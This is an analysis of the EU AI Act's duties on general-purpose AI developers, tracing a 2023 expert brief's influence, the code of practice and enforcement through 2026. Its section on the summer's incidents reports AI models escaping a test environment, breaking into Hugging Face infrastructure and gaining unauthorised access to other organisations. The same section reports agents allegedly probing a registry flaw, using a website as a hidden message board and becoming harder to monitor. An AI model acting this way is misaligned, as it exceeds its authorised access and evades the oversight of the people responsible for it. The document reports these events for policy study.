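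The Act's definition is narrower than the Council's, which the brief had endorsed. Article 3(63) requires a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, a recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data without human labels, should count. Large language models clearly qualify. A face-recognition service or a statistical model that predicts health risks usually would not, and the brief had warned that lawmakers might forget these kinds of product. Such products can still be high-risk because of their use, but their developers do not have the duties in Article 53. The new definition suits the brief's purpose better in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do and not on what its provider intended.

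On evaluation, the brief called for rigorous scrutiny of all GPAI before release, but the Act requires it only for models with systemic risk. Other developers must record the results of their evaluations, but Article 53 does not require them to run any particular test, which leaves part of the gap the brief identified. The Act comes somewhat closer to the brief's warning against narrow benchmarks. Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without fixing a test in law, and civil society organisations may support the drafting of the code of practice. The final Act dropped Parliament's requirement to involve independent experts.

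#### What remains of the disclaimer

The final Act dropped the Council's proposed Article 4c, which would have let developers avoid their GPAI duties by ruling out high-risk uses. Developers cannot exempt themselves from Articles 53 and 55 through any statement in a model's instructions.

A smaller version of the Article 4c exemption remains in Article 25(2), which applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The firm that makes the change becomes the provider, and the original provider must cooperate and supply information. In the 2024 wording of Article 25, the original provider did not have to hand over documentation if it had "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Unlike Article 4c, this clause has no good-faith test and applies whether or not the company had reason to expect misuse.

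The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, changed both the duty to cooperate and the disclaimer. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, specifies that cooperation includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. But it also extends the disclaimer to the duty to cooperate, so a company that uses the disclaimer can refuse to do any of this. The brief's objection to boilerplate exclusions therefore still applies to finished systems, though not to the basic duties on models.

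### A hiring tool under four versions of the law

The brief gave résumé screening as an example of a plainly high-risk use. Suppose a small firm uses a large company's language model, accessed over the internet, to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool under its own name.

| Version | The small firm | The large company |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | All high-risk duties | No binding duties; a recital encourages cooperation |
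| Council text, 2022, with a valid disclaimer | All high-risk duties | No GPAI duties, but it must act against misuse that it detects |
| Parliament text, 2023 | All high-risk duties | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation and registration under Article 28b, and help for the firm |
| Final Act | All high-risk duties | Documentation, information for the firm, a copyright policy and a training summary; Article 55 duties if the model has systemic risk |

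The small firm has nearly the same duties in both versions, but it can demand more help under the final Act. Under the 2021 proposal, if the firm suspected that the model marked down applicants with foreign names, it could only ask the large company for information. Under the final Act, the large company must tell the firm about the model's capabilities and limits. Article 25(4) also requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs, and the disclaimer in Article 25(2) does not affect that requirement.

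The disclaimer would matter if the firm had instead repurposed the company's finished chatbot for hiring. Under Article 25(2), the company could then refuse to cooperate if it had clearly ruled out such a change. The company could also forbid using the bare model for hiring in its contract, and the small firm would then have to find another supplier or break the terms.

Parliament's April 2023 draft would have given a firm using another company's model more protection than the final Act does. A company that offered its model as an online service would have had to keep cooperating with the firm for as long as the firm used it, unless the company handed over enough for the firm to comply alone. Unfair contract terms that a larger company imposed on a small one would not have been binding. On contract terms, the final Act provides only for voluntary templates, which the AI Office may write.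 It also doesn't require a developer below the systemic-risk threshold to test its model for bias against job applicants.

Much of what is on the small firm's side of the table does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### How much credit the brief deserves

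The case for the brief's influence rests on its timing, its publicity and its overlap with the draft of 14 April. It appeared four days before the MEPs' letter and two weeks before the political groups' deal. The Washington Post covered it in *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023), and SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that the MEPs' letter came after the experts' appeal. The draft justified the new duties partly by the downstream operator's "lack of control" over how developers build a model, which is close to the brief's argument about access.

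However, most of this overlap existed before the brief. The Council had proposed duties for developers in 2022, and the co-rapporteurs' March text already covered training data, testing and documentation. The brief itself mentions reports that Parliament was considering such obligations. It is unlikely to have shaped the structure of a draft that was dated one day later and revised an earlier version.

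The changes made after 13 April are a better test of the brief's influence, and they suggest it had little. MEPs "confirmed previous proposals" on foundation models in the final deal, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The only significant last-minute change was a requirement that generative models comply with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The other prominent addition in those weeks was the disclosure of copyrighted material, which the brief had not recommended. The brief made a distinctive request on the breadth of the definition, but Parliament confined its main duties to a narrower group of models. The disappearance of Article 4c is also weak evidence of influence, because it was an exception to a Council article that disappeared as well.

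Accounts from the time give other causes. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the rise of ChatGPT had "brutally disrupted the debate". Mangin, in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, attributed the rapporteurs' interest in general-purpose AI to recent developments and the deployment of new systems. Coulter and Mukherjee, who drew on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, named the Musk-backed pause letter but not the brief. The twelve MEPs also cited the pause letter in their own letter, saying they shared some of its concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements". They did not mention the brief, although it had been published four days earlier and dealt directly with the law they were writing.

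No known statement by an MEP, official document or scholarly history credits the brief with a change to the Act. The brief may still have had some influence, since negotiators and their staff rarely record everything they read. Its dozens of expert signatories may have made it easier to defend duties on developers when France, Germany and Italy opposed them, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it in this way. The brief most likely gave expert backing to a position that Parliament's negotiators had already taken.

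## How the duties on developers have worked since August 2025

The Act's duties on developers of GPAI models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office spent that year supporting developers, collecting information from them and discussing compliance. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. The duties therefore do not yet apply to the models people were debating when the brief came out, such as GPT-4.

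### The code of practice

The Act states the duties in general terms. The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out in detail how a developer can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

The code's transparency chapter contains a standard form on which a developer describes its model, including the architecture, intended tasks, performance and licence. Firms that build on the model receive the parts of the form they need. They can also ask for more information, and the developer has 14 days to answer if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. A small firm can therefore insist on specific information, provided the developer has it.

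Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy and reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output. That covers memorised works such as novels, but usually not memorised personal information such as someone's home address, because reproducing it usually doesn't infringe copyright.

The third chapter, on safety and security, is the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. Before release, the developer writes down in measurable terms what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a risk is above the accepted level, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and continues to monitor the model after release. According to the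 Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer must update the framework behind this process after incidents or significant changes to the model.

The brief left open how to require testing without agreed tests. The duties partly answer this by making the developer choose a standard in advance, so it cannot relax the standard when a model turns out worse than expected. But only the AI Office's willingness to object prevents a developer from choosing a lenient standard at the start.

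Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list does not include hate speech, biased output or leaks of personal data, which are the harms the brief described. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide what counts. The chapter is closer to the concerns of the people who signed the brief and worked on catastrophic risks than to the concerns set out in the brief itself.

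Signatories must have independent outside experts evaluate these models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or that they could not find a qualified evaluator. This requirement restores some of what the final Act dropped from Parliament's text. The public sees little of the results, because developers have to publish summaries only for models that may be riskier than comparable ones already available in the EU.

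OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. By January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

### Which models and firms the rules cover

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on who has these duties. Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be GPAI if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. A model above this threshold doesn't count as GPAI if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, and one below it can still qualify if it is unusually general.

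Most of the less conspicuous technologies that the brief recommended covering fail this test. Face-recognition models and statistical models that predict which patients will fall ill generate none of the listed outputs. Speech recognition fails because the task is too narrow. In the guidelines' example, a model that only transcribes speech is not GPAI even though it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. The same reasoning would exclude a model that only translates, but a large language model that translates and does many other tasks is covered.

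The guidelines also treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a GPAI model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm does not know that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. The firm's duties as a provider cover only what it changed.

Few firms will come near this limit. Suppose a developer trained a model on six trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A recruitment firm that fine-tuned the whole model would become a provider only after training it on about two trillion more tokens. A few hundred thousand CVs would contain well under one per cent of that number.

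The limit suits the brief's purpose in one way, because customers do not become responsible for the underlying model through ordinary fine-tuning. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A firm could use very little training to introduce the kind of bias that Steed and colleagues traced to fine-tuning data, without acquiring any duties as a model provider. The Act relies on its high-risk rules to deal with such a firm.

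### Who drafted the code

The brief had recommended that regulators consult civil society and independent researchers on how to evaluate models. On paper, the code was drafted with very wide consultation. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national authorities. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in four working groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

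Before the code was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that the participants had not had equal access. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". They said large technology companies, particularly American ones, used these advantages to lobby the Commission for a weaker code.

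The Commission had openly planned some of this difference in access. When it announced the process in 2024, it said it would invite model developers to separate workshops with the experts leading the groups, because the code was mainly addressed to developers. There is a practical case for this, since a testing requirement is useless if no developer can carry it out. But the workshops also gave the companies subject to the rules extra chances to argue about them, which most other participants did not have. Unequal access does not prove that the companies got what they wanted, and Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that at least one did not. Still, in judging how well the process answered the brief's request, the number of participants matters less than who could speak directly to the drafters.

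### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), gain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order a developer to take corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is three per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure, including how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

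Firms that build on GPAI models can now report a developer to the AI Office through a dedicated confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A small firm that cannot negotiate with a large supplier can at least complain without the supplier learning its identity.

#### The first requests for information

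The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Their contents varied. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

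The questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had previously found that many developers published only cursory summaries, or none. The year without enforcement had thus not secured compliance with one of the Act's simpler duties, which is also close to the brief's demand for scrutiny of data.

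In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI developers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He infers from the requests that the office now expects developers to have checked whether their models qualify, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the code or met its three chapters by other means. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it does not answer that.

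#### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. These incidents, which few people had in mind in 2023, were the first serious test of the duties. Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as 高 reported, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

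Benifei's complaint needs some qualification, because OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, though it is unclear whether it did so before publishing the post. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about another incident, its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had made the activity public and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The company had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

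The Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

A larger gap concerns testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Office can act on a model's escape during a test. The brief argued for covering development because of flawed data, but its argument also fits these incidents, in which the damage happened before any customer had used the model and only the developer could have prevented it.

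The Commission has pressed ahead despite the dispute. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this remark new in connection with actual incidents. On 9 October the Commission convened its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, signed the brief in 2023. A few days later Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

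According to reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

#### Pace and staffing

Axel Voss, the conservative MEP who had wanted stricter copyright rules in 2023, said this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his criticism and a New York Times investigation, which found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. The AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit, the same number that Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave earlier in the year.

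The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even with enough funding, the EU may struggle to recruit them on its terms. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions.

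Staffing matters because the safety chapter relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those reports, for example on evaluation results and computing power. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations of models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The requests are a reasonable start, since the office needs evidence before it can penalise anyone. But if the office can read a developer's report and cannot repeat its tests, it is in much the same position as the downstream firms that the brief raised concerns about.

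### The postponed high-risk rules

While the rules for developers were becoming enforceable, the EU delayed those for high-risk uses. In July 2025 Regnier promised "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, but by November the Commission was preparing a delay. Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, to allow time for guidance and technical standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The resulting amendments, known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have applied.

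The rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Wilson Sonsini notes that the omnibus left the general-purpose AI duties and the AI Office's new powers in place.

For now, the company that trained a language model must document it and answer the AI Office's questions, while a small firm that turns the model into a hiring tool has none of the high-risk duties. This is the reverse of the imbalance the policy brief warned about. The firm must still follow the Act's bans and transparency rules, as well as the EU's older laws on discrimination and data protection.

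The delay also weakens the duties on developers, because some of those duties exist to help other firms comply. Article 25's requirement for a written agreement with the developer is one of the high-risk rules, so the small firm must wait for that as well. Some preparation for the later rules is still under way. According to Uuk, the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that certain organisations using high-risk systems will need to assess the effects on people's rights.

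Until December 2027, the Act does not require the firm selling the hiring tool to test it for bias against job applicants. The developer of the underlying model might have to run such a test, but only if the model has systemic risk and the developer counts that bias as a systemic risk.
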